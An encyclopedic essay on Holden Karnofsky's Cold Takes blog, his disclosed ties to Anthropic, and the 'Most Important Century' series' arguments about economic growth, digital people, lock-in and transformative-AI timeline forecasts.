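# Cold Takes: Holden Karnofsky's blog and the "Most Important Century" series

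## The blog, its author and its influence

Cold Takes is a blog by Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist who now works on safety planning at the AI company Anthropic. He started it in July 2021, while he was co-CEO of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and published his last post in January 2024. Its best-known part is the "Most Important Century" series, in which Karnofsky argues that AI able to automate science could arrive this century and determine humanity's long-run future. In later posts he asks how such AI could go wrong and what companies, governments and individuals should do about it.

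The name Cold Takes is a play on "hot takes". Karnofsky explained in *First Post* (2021) that he wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them, sometimes much longer, and tried to publish things that would still be worth reading. He described his intended readers in *New blog* (2021), a post on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, which is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. He had in mind people who like the movement's questions but may have no background in them. He planned one long piece and a couple of shorter ones a week.

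The series ran from 13 July to 15 September 2021. Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series* roadmap lists eleven posts, to which Karnofsky added a guest post on AI alignment and several supplements, two of them about weak points in his argument. Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* page also offers the series as a podcast, a single printable PDF, a free ePub and a Kindle edition for $0.99, the lowest price Karnofsky could set.

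### From charity ratings to AI

Karnofsky came to AI from charity evaluation, a history he described to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein (2021) in *Transcript*. Around 2006, he and a coworker, Elie Hassenfeld, wanted a website that would tell them where a donation would help the most people. The evaluators of the time mostly reported how much a charity spent on overhead, which he thought was beside the point. So he and Hassenfeld built GiveWell, which looks for charities whose work is proven, cheap for what it achieves, and able to absorb more money. He told Klein that the first recommendation that really met those criteria was the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets at about $5 each. GiveWell put the cost of saving a life that way at $3,000 to $5,000.

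Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell after GiveWell's two founders met Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who wanted to give away their fortune. A single rich family can take risks that a public website should not recommend to everyone. Karnofsky called the resulting approach "hits-based giving", in which most grants may disappoint if an occasional one succeeds on a huge scale. Some of the money went to causes that follow from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. According to Harvard's *Holden Karnofsky* profile, Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. It gave $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

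Karnofsky took leave in February 2023 to work on AI safety directly, and in April 2024 he joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, as a visiting scholar. In January 2025 he moved to Anthropic. The company did not announce the hire, but Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* after he changed his LinkedIn profile. He is a member of technical staff and works mainly on the company's responsible scaling policy, its commitment to match safety measures to what its models can do. The hire made news partly because Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive.

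### What he disclosed

Much of the research behind the series came from Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was co-CEO. He disclosed this in *AI Timelines*, under the table that summarises his forecasting evidence. Six of the reports in the table were Open Philanthropy analyses. Outside experts reviewed four of them. Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that the other two, one on long-run economic growth and one on the record of past AI forecasts, had no such review.

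In the same post he cautioned against leaving AI forecasts entirely to the people who build AI, comparing this to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The comparison applied to his own household, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had worked at OpenAI before she and her brother Dario left with colleagues to found Anthropic. In the acknowledgements on the series page, Karnofsky thanks "my wife Daniela Amodei" for reading the earliest drafts and names Dario as one of three people from whom a huge amount of his thinking comes. He does not mention there that either of them ran an AI company.

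In a footnote to the February 2023 Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, used to work at OpenAI and held equity in both. The disclosure mattered because he argued in the post that careful AI companies also need to succeed commercially, which is close to Anthropic's own argument for why it should exist. He declined to name the companies he thought were doing well, to avoid an argument about whom he had and had not linked to. The forum post *Who, in practice, pulls the EA-world fire alarm?* quotes an interview in which he calls himself "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be" about Anthropic.

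Karnofsky never put a figure on the stake. In an undated forum comment, he wrote that he had expected readers to assume it was significant, that he had now edited a post to say so, and that readers did not need the exact amount. A figure has since emerged from Anthropic's move to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that each co-founder held about 240 million shares and that they had promised to give most of the money away. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

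Karnofsky defended himself in a discussion of his 2024 post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He said that he had publicly stated that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he believed almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect. He added that he did not expect everyone to find this reassuring. This is a decent defence of his policy advice but a weaker defence of the series' thesis, because anyone who believes that AI is about to remake the world economy has a reason to think AI companies are worth a great deal, even if they also think those companies are dangerous.

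Karnofsky has not updated the blog since he joined Anthropic. Cold Takes' *About* (2021) listed him as co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which he later changed to the Carnegie post. As of August 2026, nineteen months into his job at Anthropic, Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* still listed him at Carnegie and did not mention Anthropic. The line under the forecasting table still described him as co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, and as of June 2026 the 2023 footnote still covered only his wife's employment and shares. He has probably neglected a dormant site rather than tried to conceal his position, since he discusses it openly elsewhere. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introduced him as someone with a "big financial stake" in Anthropic whom nobody could regard as independent. But the series is what newcomers read, and they will not learn from it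 that its author works for an AI company.

### The rest of the blog

More than half of the posts have nothing to do with AI. Their main link to the series is a method that Karnofsky described in "Minimal-Trust Investigations". He wrote that most of his beliefs come from trusting other people, but that he occasionally suspends that trust and investigates one question as deeply as he can, partly to find out whom he should trust on other questions. He said this had shaped the way he thinks more than any other activity. "Learning By Writing" explains how he does this in practice, by writing down a conclusion far too early, then looking for what is wrong with it and revising. A joke post with the same outlook reviews the evidence on whether X causes Y. In it, he admits that he has forgotten what X and Y were and suggests that the review would be correct for most choices of either.

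The history posts are the most closely related to the AI argument. In "Where's Today's Beethoven?" Karnofsky observed that the most admired figures in art and science come disproportionately from long ago, although far more people are alive now and far more of them are educated. He took this as a sign that innovation has stagnated relative to the number of potential innovators. This is relevant to the series, where he gives great weight to what would happen if AI increased the supply of minds working on new ideas. "Has Life Gotten Better?" covers much more than the usual few centuries. He answers yes for the period since the Industrial Revolution and "Ehhhh", in the title of one instalment, for the long era before it.

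The most useful post on ethics is probably "Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny", in which Karnofsky compares the world to a ship whose crew disagree about how to help. Some want to go faster, some want to work out where the ship is heading, and others want to hold it where it is, treat the people aboard more fairly, or overthrow whoever is in charge. He argues that many disagreements about doing good are between these positions, and that each position depends on a view of history its holders seldom defend. Klein responded to the post on Twitter, and Karnofsky, who does not tweet, replied on the blog a few weeks later in *Cold Links*. Karnofsky also wrote a series on why descriptions of utopia tend to repel people, and in "Future-Proof Ethics" he looked for moral principles that later generations would not be ashamed of.

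Karnofsky wrote about institutions as an insider. He published "Nonprofit Boards are Weird" in June 2022, the year after he left OpenAI's board. In it he complained that such boards hold great formal power while their members are inattentive and answer to almost nobody. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, he posted about it on the EA Forum but never on Cold Takes. FTX had ties to his field, since its founder had backed work on AI risk and the company had put $500 million into Anthropic.

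### What the series changed

Effective altruism had started turning toward AI well before July 2021. When Klein introduced Karnofsky to his listeners that October, he described the movement's split between bed nets and "killer artificial intelligence" as established, and presented Karnofsky as the person who best embodied both sides.

Karnofsky had changed his mind years earlier. In a 2014 conversation with people worried about AI, he had said that he could see how to do good in Africa but not for the far future. In the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, released in January 2023, Dwarkesh Patel read this back to him and asked what had happened. Karnofsky said that more than half of the change had what he called a boring answer, which was that he kept thinking about the problem and learned what research might reduce the risk. He attributed close to half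 to progress in deep learning, which made it easier to imagine existing methods leading to very powerful systems. He also told Patel that the thesis was "not my idea at all".

The research also predated the series. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) recalled that when he joined at the start of 2019, Open Philanthropy was setting up a team to investigate the hypotheses behind its priorities. Their slogan was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust its staff could follow it and either come to agree or show where it went wrong. It took GiveWell's public write-ups on bed nets as a model. Carlsmith wrote that the series "summarized and expanded on many threads in this research". Karnofsky described the series more modestly, making "few-to-no claims to originality".

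The series could bring its case to people who would never open a long technical report, and there are signs that it did, though it did not start Open Philanthropy's AI work or supply most of its ideas. The moderators of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed, reposted the series, and one of them introduced Karnofsky's roadmap as perhaps the most compelling case in print that we live in an exceptionally important time. The posts collected on EA Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page include an animated version, a writing prize, an Italian translation and several critiques. Readers' votes on the same page are a crude measure, but they suggest that the series was not exceptionally popular within the movement. Its opening post has 218 points, while Karnofsky's career advice for longtermists, from a month before the blog began, has 447 and his FTX post has 644.

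Klein is a good example of what the series achieved with a wider public. He presented it to a New York Times audience and warned them that the episode would go to "some very strange places". He said that he had a lot of trouble believing the wilder predictions, but he thought they were worth considering.

Commentators disagree about whether Open Philanthropy promoted its conclusions as well as publishing them. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he believed the organisation had bad estimates of when powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, that those estimates controlled funding, and that it publicly promoted them. A commenter with some inside knowledge replied in the thread that Open Philanthropy published its reports to improve the discussion and had no goal of promoting a view. That may well be true of the reports, but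 it is harder to maintain about the series, which Karnofsky described in *AI Timelines* as an attempted step toward "broader credibility" for the hypothesis. He argued that wider acceptance would also draw out the best rebuttals.

It is nearly impossible to attribute anything that happened after 2022 to the series. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, fourteen months after the last post in the series, and from then on anyone could form an opinion about AI by using it. In the meantime, FTX money had also flowed into AI risk work and then disappeared. Even a sharp jump in survey answers or grant totals between 2021 and 2023 would therefore be weak evidence of the series' influence. Its effect on policy is even harder to trace. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working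 for years behind the scenes, though he allows that AI risk writings had influenced many of them years earlier. The best place to look for the series' effect is probably in who decided to work on the problem, though nobody can measure that effect.

### Winding down

The archive of *Cold Takes* lists 64 posts from the second half of 2021, 31 from 2022, seven from 2023 and one from 2024. The subjects also narrowed. After a post in early September 2022, Karnofsky published nothing for nearly three months. His next eleven posts were all on AI risk, and the first appeared the day before ChatGPT was released. He announced his leave from Open Philanthropy on 23 February 2023, published two more posts within the week, and then nothing until the last post, a list of job openings, on 18 January 2024. According to ooh.directory's *Cold Takes* entry, he began that post by acknowledging that it was his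 first in almost a year and that "I'm no longer prioritizing this blog". On the About page, he tells visitors to expect few new pieces, if any, and recommends the old ones.

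## How the series argues that this century could decide the future

In the roadmap to *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of the posts, Karnofsky writes that there is a good chance people will develop technologies this century that push "humans as we know them" out of their leading role in history. He adds that whatever replaces them could found highly stable civilizations that populate the whole galaxy for billions of years. The replacement might be digital people (detailed computer simulations of people) or misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its designers did not intend). Karnofsky thinks it is very unclear whether any of this would be good. He claims only that it could go many different ways and that people alive today have some chance of affecting the outcome.

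Karnofsky works backwards from the far future. He argues that humanity may well settle the galaxy eventually, and that a technology that copied minds could make this happen soon. He turns to AI last, as the most likely way for this to start within decades.

### What "most important" means

Karnofsky gives his title two meanings in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. The first is that this century is the best opportunity humans will ever have to influence a large future run by beings unlike them. The second, more ambitious meaning is that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because some set of values becomes permanent during it. His odds for both depend on PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), his name for one or more AI systems that can do all the human work needed to speed up science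 and technology. If someone builds PASTA this century, he gives the first claim at least a 50% chance of being true and the second at least 25%, though he says he does not mean these numbers precisely.

Some critics on the EA Forum found this too vague to argue with, because Karnofsky never offers a measure of importance for comparing centuries and mixes his definition with his reasons for thinking this century meets it. Others objected that every century shapes all the centuries after it. On that view, the people who began the Scientific Revolution have as good a claim to living in the most important century as anyone alive now, since nobody would be building AI without them.

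Karnofsky answers the objection about earlier centuries in a footnote. He accepts that they affected the future, but says the effects were chaotic and unpredictable compared with what people can do close to the transition. This distinction is sensible, and it nearly supplies the missing measure of how much a century matters, which is the extent to which people living in it can knowingly steer what comes later. That standard is hard for the series to meet, because it ends by advising readers not to rush into action when so much is uncertain.

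The charge of vagueness applies more to Karnofsky's remark that he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call, and would still think the general idea right if the title turned out to be wrong. The remark is candid, but it makes the title very hard to refute. The more modest claim that humans could soon stop being the main force in events is the one worth testing.

### Why every forecast is strange

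Karnofsky had been sceptical for years because someone who believes he lives at the turning point of galactic history is probably deluded, and he opened the series with this objection. "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild" argues that even on more conservative views, people alive now would be among the first tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. Disappointing progress in AI might delay settling the galaxy by 500 years, or civilizations might fall and rise again and delay it by 100,000. But the universe is nearly 14 billion years old, and Karnofsky estimates that ships no faster than existing spacecraft would need another 1.4 billion to reach the edge of the galaxy. On a chart of that length, a delay of 100,000 years is less than a pixel wide.

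The doubter can also say that expansion will never happen. Space settlement may be impossible, or nobody may want it. Humans may die out and leave no intelligent machines behind, or hidden aliens may be waiting to stop human expansion. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined chance of more than 50%. But he finds it wild to be nearly certain that one of them is true, since that takes great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over immense periods. He also discusses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilizations. His preferred explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that humanity has already taken the hardest steps. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him far from this view, because whatever had stopped others from spreading would probably stop humans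 too.

This answers the charge of delusion well, but it only shows that the era is unusual. The argument depends on treating 100,000 years as negligible, so it can't be used to single out one century from the next thousand. Karnofsky concedes that the slow version is less urgent for people alive now, so he needs a reason to expect rapid change.

### Copying minds

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who steps inside. Each copy costs something to make, but it has the original's skills and memories and needs no upbringing. He playfully considers what copies of Beyoncé or the American president might do, but he is mainly interested in economic growth.

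In standard economic models, output depends on how many people work, how much capital they have, and how productive they are. People add to output both by working and by having ideas that raise productivity. For most of history, extra output also allowed people to raise more children. This created a loop in which more ideas led to more output, then more people, then more ideas. In an economy with this loop, the growth rate keeps rising.

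Karnofsky gives a toy version in an endnote. A hundred people produce 100 units of goods, and making a copy of a person takes 10 units, so they make ten copies. They also have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units, up 15.5%. That is enough for between 11 and 12 more copies. With another 5% gain in productivity, output in the third year is about 134 units, up 16%. The acceleration is slight at first, but each person now produces enough for more copies than before, and Karnofsky's spreadsheet eventually produced numbers too large for Google Sheets. When he made the population grow at a steady exponential rate instead, the spreadsheet handled about a thousand simulated years without trouble.

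In reality, the loop broke during the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Extra output then raised incomes but not the population, and growth settled at a few percent a year. A Duplicator would restore the loop, because money could again buy more minds. Karnofsky thinks the world economy, which now doubles every few decades, could then double every year or every month until it reached physical limits. He adds in a footnote that new ideas tend to get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the number of minds grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

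Karnofsky's historical evidence comes mostly from *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which his colleague David Roodman published at Open Philanthropy in 2020. Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In a later forum comment, he gave his equation as roughly g = s × y^B, where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy, and s and B are constants. The economy doubles at fixed intervals if B is zero and at ever shorter intervals if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which means that, leaving out random shocks, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before (2^−0.55 ≈ 0.68). Intervals that shrink by a fixed ratio add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

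With random shocks included, the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. Tom Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the same model gives a 50% chance that growth reaches 30% a year by 2043.

Roodman reads the infinity in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could explode or collapse, and nobody involved expects infinite output. When he added natural resources to a related model, the boom exhausted them and output crashed. He also reports that growth was faster in the 19th century than his main model predicts from earlier data, and has been slower than it predicts since 1990. He cites a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. By the time Roodman was writing, population growth had instead fallen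 by half from its 1968 peak.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied the loop to AI. He defined explosive growth as at least 30% a year, enough to double the economy every two to three years. If AI systems could replace human workers, including researchers, extra output would pay for more AI systems, as it once supported more children. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He also thought stagnation highly plausible, because slowing population growth will supply fewer new researchers. In a survey he reported, every expert gave a 90% chance that growth in income per person would average under 5% a year this century, though they had not been shown the longer history or asked about AI.

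Ben Garfinkel challenged this account of history in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He found very little evidence that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. Most of the premodern figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, one influential set of estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE comes from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought a one-off jump explained this at least as well as a long acceleration.

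In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano provisionally accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but he argued that continuous acceleration is the simpler model and fits the more reliable data since 1500. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to the same kind of explosion. But he found it quite plausible that growth had sped up in separate episodes, all of which might be over.

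Karnofsky replied in *A note on historical economic growth* that even if growth had sped up in separate episodes, another could still follow. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 treated history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last, and calculated that the next might double the economy every two weeks or less. Karnofsky admitted that nothing guarantees such a pattern and that his case would be somewhat weaker without continuous acceleration. That assessment seems about right, since a theory of what happens when economic output can be used to create more minds does not depend on ancient population figures. But Hanson's extrapolation rests on very few transitions, and Garfinkel's critique removes most of the reason to think the historical trend already points to an explosion.

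### Why growth cannot go on like this

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that even growth of a few percent a year, which many readers still expect because it is all anyone remembers, could not last another 8,200 years. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, so after 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its original size. Karnofsky then takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 × 10^12 suns of 2 × 10^30 kilograms each, and divides it by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10^−27 kilograms, to get about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Each atom would have to support around six economies the size of today's. Nobody could fetch more atoms from outside the galaxy, because leaving it within 8,200 years would require travel far faster than light.

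So growth at this rate has to end, and Karnofsky sees three main ways that could happen. It could fade into stagnation, accelerate until it hits the limits, or end in a collapse caused by something like a pandemic or a nuclear war. If growth accelerated, it would hit the limits sooner. By his figures, an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

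A reader on the EA Forum found the connection between GDP and atoms unclear, and others asked why value could not keep rising without more material. Karnofsky responded in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagined a second of bliss worth as much as the world's annual output, then a year of such seconds, then as many people living such a year as there are atoms in the galaxy. Annual growth of 2% would reach that total value in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later the total would need to be some 20 billion times higher still. He conceded that this does not prove such growth impossible, but he saw no good reason to extend a trend only a couple of centuries old across ten thousand years.

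The calculation makes a convincing case that growth cannot continue at its current rate for another ten thousand years. But growth could continue at that rate for another eighty centuries without breaking any limit, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a change before 2100. Karnofsky concludes only that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. That weakens the presumption that steady growth is the natural state of things.

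### Digital people and lock-in

The Duplicator is a comic-strip machine, and digital people are Karnofsky's realistic version of it. He asks readers to picture a computer simulation of a particular person that reacts to its virtual surroundings just as the original would. It could do most office work from a virtual desk, or control a robot body. Its owner could copy it like any other software and, according to *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, perhaps run it thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain. Karnofsky assumes that digital people would be conscious and should have human rights. Without those rights, whoever controlled the server would have almost unlimited power over them.

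That power also makes lock-in possible, a state in which a society's rulers or values stay fixed for an extremely long time. Digital people need not age or die. A ruler who controlled their environment could program it to return to an earlier state whenever someone threatened his position or a forbidden religion gained ground. An outsider could still destroy the server, but after a period of space settlement, it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. Karnofsky finds this disturbing, but notes that the same method could permanently protect human rights.

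Karnofsky soon came to consider lock-in one of the two weakest parts of the series, and in November 2021 he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. There he asks why no emperor has ever managed to keep a society from changing. Rulers die, generations replace one another, governments cannot watch everyone, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove all of these obstacles. It would not obviously remove the threat of attack by other societies, an objection Hanson had raised on his own blog, Overcoming Bias. Karnofsky answered that whoever built PASTA first might gain a lead equivalent to centuries of progress, great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

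Karnofsky also suggests that more and more societies should end up locked in over time, because an open society can choose lock-in at any point, while a locked society never gets to choose again. This holds only if locked societies can survive competition from their neighbours, which is the point in dispute. His fallback argument is stronger: if competition never ends, the hardest-working and most aggressive beings might fill the galaxy, which would also be a predictable outcome. A century that settled whether the future would be locked in, competitive or truly open would still matter enormously. If lock-in is impossible, the half of the thesis about the galaxy fails, but this century would still be humans' last chance to shape the handover to something else.

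### PASTA and the last one percent

Karnofsky expects AI to do the research needed to build digital people, or to have an equally large effect in some other way. He does not expect anyone to build them by ordinary means this century. PASTA would be transformative AI, his term for AI powerful enough to bring the world into a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. It would also complete the feedback loop by itself, because AI systems are software and their owners can copy them.

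Karnofsky describes how AI could learn to do science through trial and error. Programmers once wrote rules for chess computers by hand. Now they can let a system play an enormous number of games while a training process adjusts it toward whatever wins, and nobody needs to understand how it chooses its moves. With enough computing power and suitable tasks, the same process might produce systems that do scientific work before anyone has worked out how scientists think. Science is harder to train for in one respect, because a game of chess has a clear winner within minutes, while a scientific idea may take years to test.

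Karnofsky avoids the usual term "artificial general intelligence" because PASTA could be narrower. Several specialised systems would count as PASTA if together they could do the work of research. They would not need to think like people or do everything people can do.

AI would, however, have to do nearly all of the work. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, published in October 2021, Karnofsky called this the weakest point in the series. AI might automate 99% of what science needs and still have to wait for the rest, perhaps because it could design experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulators to approve them. Suppose a project has a hundred steps of equal length and AI does ninety of them instantly. The project then takes a tenth of the time, and improving AI on those ninety steps can't shorten it further. With ninety-nine steps automated, the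 project could go at most a hundred times faster, which would still be extraordinary. A lot therefore depends on how long the remaining step takes, since it could be a signature or a five-year clinical trial.

Karnofsky replied that AI would not have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough to automate the design and production of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Those industries could supply one another with energy, materials and computing power, and the growth would be transformative even if the work of barbers and judges did not change. He admitted that he had not shown in detail how AI could do this.

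The reply only partly solves the problem, because the industries on his list have to build physical things, which takes time. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives the example of Waymo, which basically has working self-driving technology but will still need years to expand before most taxis are driverless. Robots that build robots might shorten such delays, but someone would still have to build the first few million robots.

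Economists still disagree widely about how much AI would add to growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, with those who think growth above 30% a year is plausible. Their own model of automation produced growth surges more easily than they had expected. RAND found that annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average if AI could completely replace human workers than if it could only assist them, and presents its results as an upper bound on the benefits. That gain would be very large by normal standards, but it is only about an eighth of the 30% that counts as explosive. This is awkward for Karnofsky, who thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people should be enough for explosive growth.

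## When the series expected transformative AI, and how the forecast has fared

The thesis depends on someone building PASTA this century. In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

Multiplying the last figure by his odds for what would follow gives about 33% (2/3 × 1/2) for the modest meaning of "most important century" and about 17% (2/3 × 1/4) for the ambitious one. Karnofsky rounded these to 15–30%.

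### The burden of proof

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had already argued against such claims in his work on whether we live at the "hinge of history". If humanity survives for long, the people alive today are a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the most influential. Only very strong evidence could outweigh this. MacAskill added that later generations will probably know more than we do, so they may use their influence better.

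Karnofsky restated the objection in centuries. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years (500 to 50,000 centuries), depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the total doubles, and the chance that any given century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million.

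Karnofsky replied that most of those centuries were never serious candidates. For nearly all of prehistory, there were few people and little technological progress to build on. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, and it has already produced computers and space probes. If it starts settling the galaxy at some point in the next 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which settlement starts. He said this was still about 100 times lower than his figures. The gap is actually 150 to 300 times, and evidence about this particular century has to account for it.

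Karnofsky had some general evidence of that kind, such as the fact that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. But he relied mostly on evidence about AI. When a reader pressed him on growth, he said that from economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at maybe 5–10%.

Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" estimates the chance of human-level AI using almost no information about AI itself. It considers only how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. The classic formula for such problems, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of success within the next n years at n/(N + n + 1) after N years of failure. Counting from 1956, when AI research began, there had been 65 years of failure by 2021, so the chance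 of success by 2036 would be 15/81, or about 19%. The rule's estimates are too high at the start, since it gives even odds of success in the first year. Davidson began from more sceptical assumptions and also counted researchers and computing power as measures of effort. His best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

Karnofsky described these figures as lower than his own "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036, but for 2060 his 50% implies odds almost seven times those implied by the report's 13%. The report does refute the argument that decades of failure show AI is far off, because a few decades is not long for a hard problem.

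Freddie deBoer made a blunter version of the hinge objection in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* in 2024. He assumed 300,000 years of human existence and a 100-year life, and asked why anyone should expect their life to include the most important period. He thought people believe this because they want to be important themselves. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He first corrected deBoer's figure for 100 years as a share of 300,000 from 0.33% to 0.033%. He then pointed out that only some events, such as asteroid strikes, are spread evenly over time. Great inventions are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, and Alexander estimated that about 15% of all technological and economic progress had happened within deBoer's lifetime. History has seen two economic revolutions, farming and industry, so he put the chance of a third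 within a lifetime at about 30%.

That 30% is fragile because it comes from two past events and a debatable measure of progress. But deBoer's calendar is clearly the wrong scale for an event that requires computers. His suspicion about motives is harder to answer with arithmetic, and it is a good reason to look closely at the evidence about AI.

### Asking the experts

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky thought that forecasting AI by extrapolating its capabilities would work only if AI were "polite" enough to pass a 4th-grade science exam, then a 5th-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-worthy research over several decades. He didn't expect that, since computers beat the world's best chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. AI researchers also disagreed wildly about which results were impressive. Language models have since progressed from school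 exams to research mathematics in roughly the order he described, but over years rather than decades.

The best survey available to Karnofsky was from 2017. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' answers implied about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, close to his own estimates.

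Other answers in the same survey were inconsistent with these. The median date for machines that could do every task was about 2061, but for machines that could do AI research, which is one of those tasks, it was about 2104. Researchers who were asked instead when all occupations would be fully automatable gave a median of about 2138. Karnofsky concluded that they had not thought very hard about the questions, and he called the survey consistent with his forecast but "potentially not very informative". He was right to discount it, because a change of wording moved the median by 77 years, which shows that the experts had no settled opinion.

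### Biological anchors

Karnofsky relied most on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her "biological anchors" method estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model comparable to a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when someone will be able to afford it. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains how she made these estimates.

Cotra first estimated how large a transformative model would have to be. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, and she treated each one as roughly equivalent to a connection between brain cells. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters, fewer than the number of connections in a mouse brain. She assumed that a transformative model would have to be ten times the size of a human brain, in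 case artificial networks are less efficient than biological ones.

A bigger model uses more computing power each time it attempts a task, and learning takes an enormous number of attempts. The length of the task therefore matters a great deal, because a million attempts at a months-long research project would take far more computing power than a million attempts at labelling a photograph. Some long tasks can be broken into short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay. Nobody knew whether science could be broken up in this way, and technical reviewers disputed this part of the report more than any other.

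At 2021 prices, the most demanding version of this training would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected AI companies to eventually be able to spend $1 trillion or more on a single model. Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms would then have to cut the cost by a factor of a million, or about twenty halvings. Her forecast dates are when the falling cost would come within companies' growing budgets.

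She repeated the calculation with other assumptions. The most demanding version assumed that transformative AI would need as much computation as all the animals in history had performed, on the theory that this would be enough to repeat evolution. Even that version gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Combining the versions, Karnofsky reported more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives slightly earlier dates for the same report, 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

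### Yudkowsky's attack

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He observed that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thought computation was no better a guide, because brains and AI systems use it in such different ways. How much computation AI needs depends on how much people know about building it, and nobody has a graph of that knowledge.

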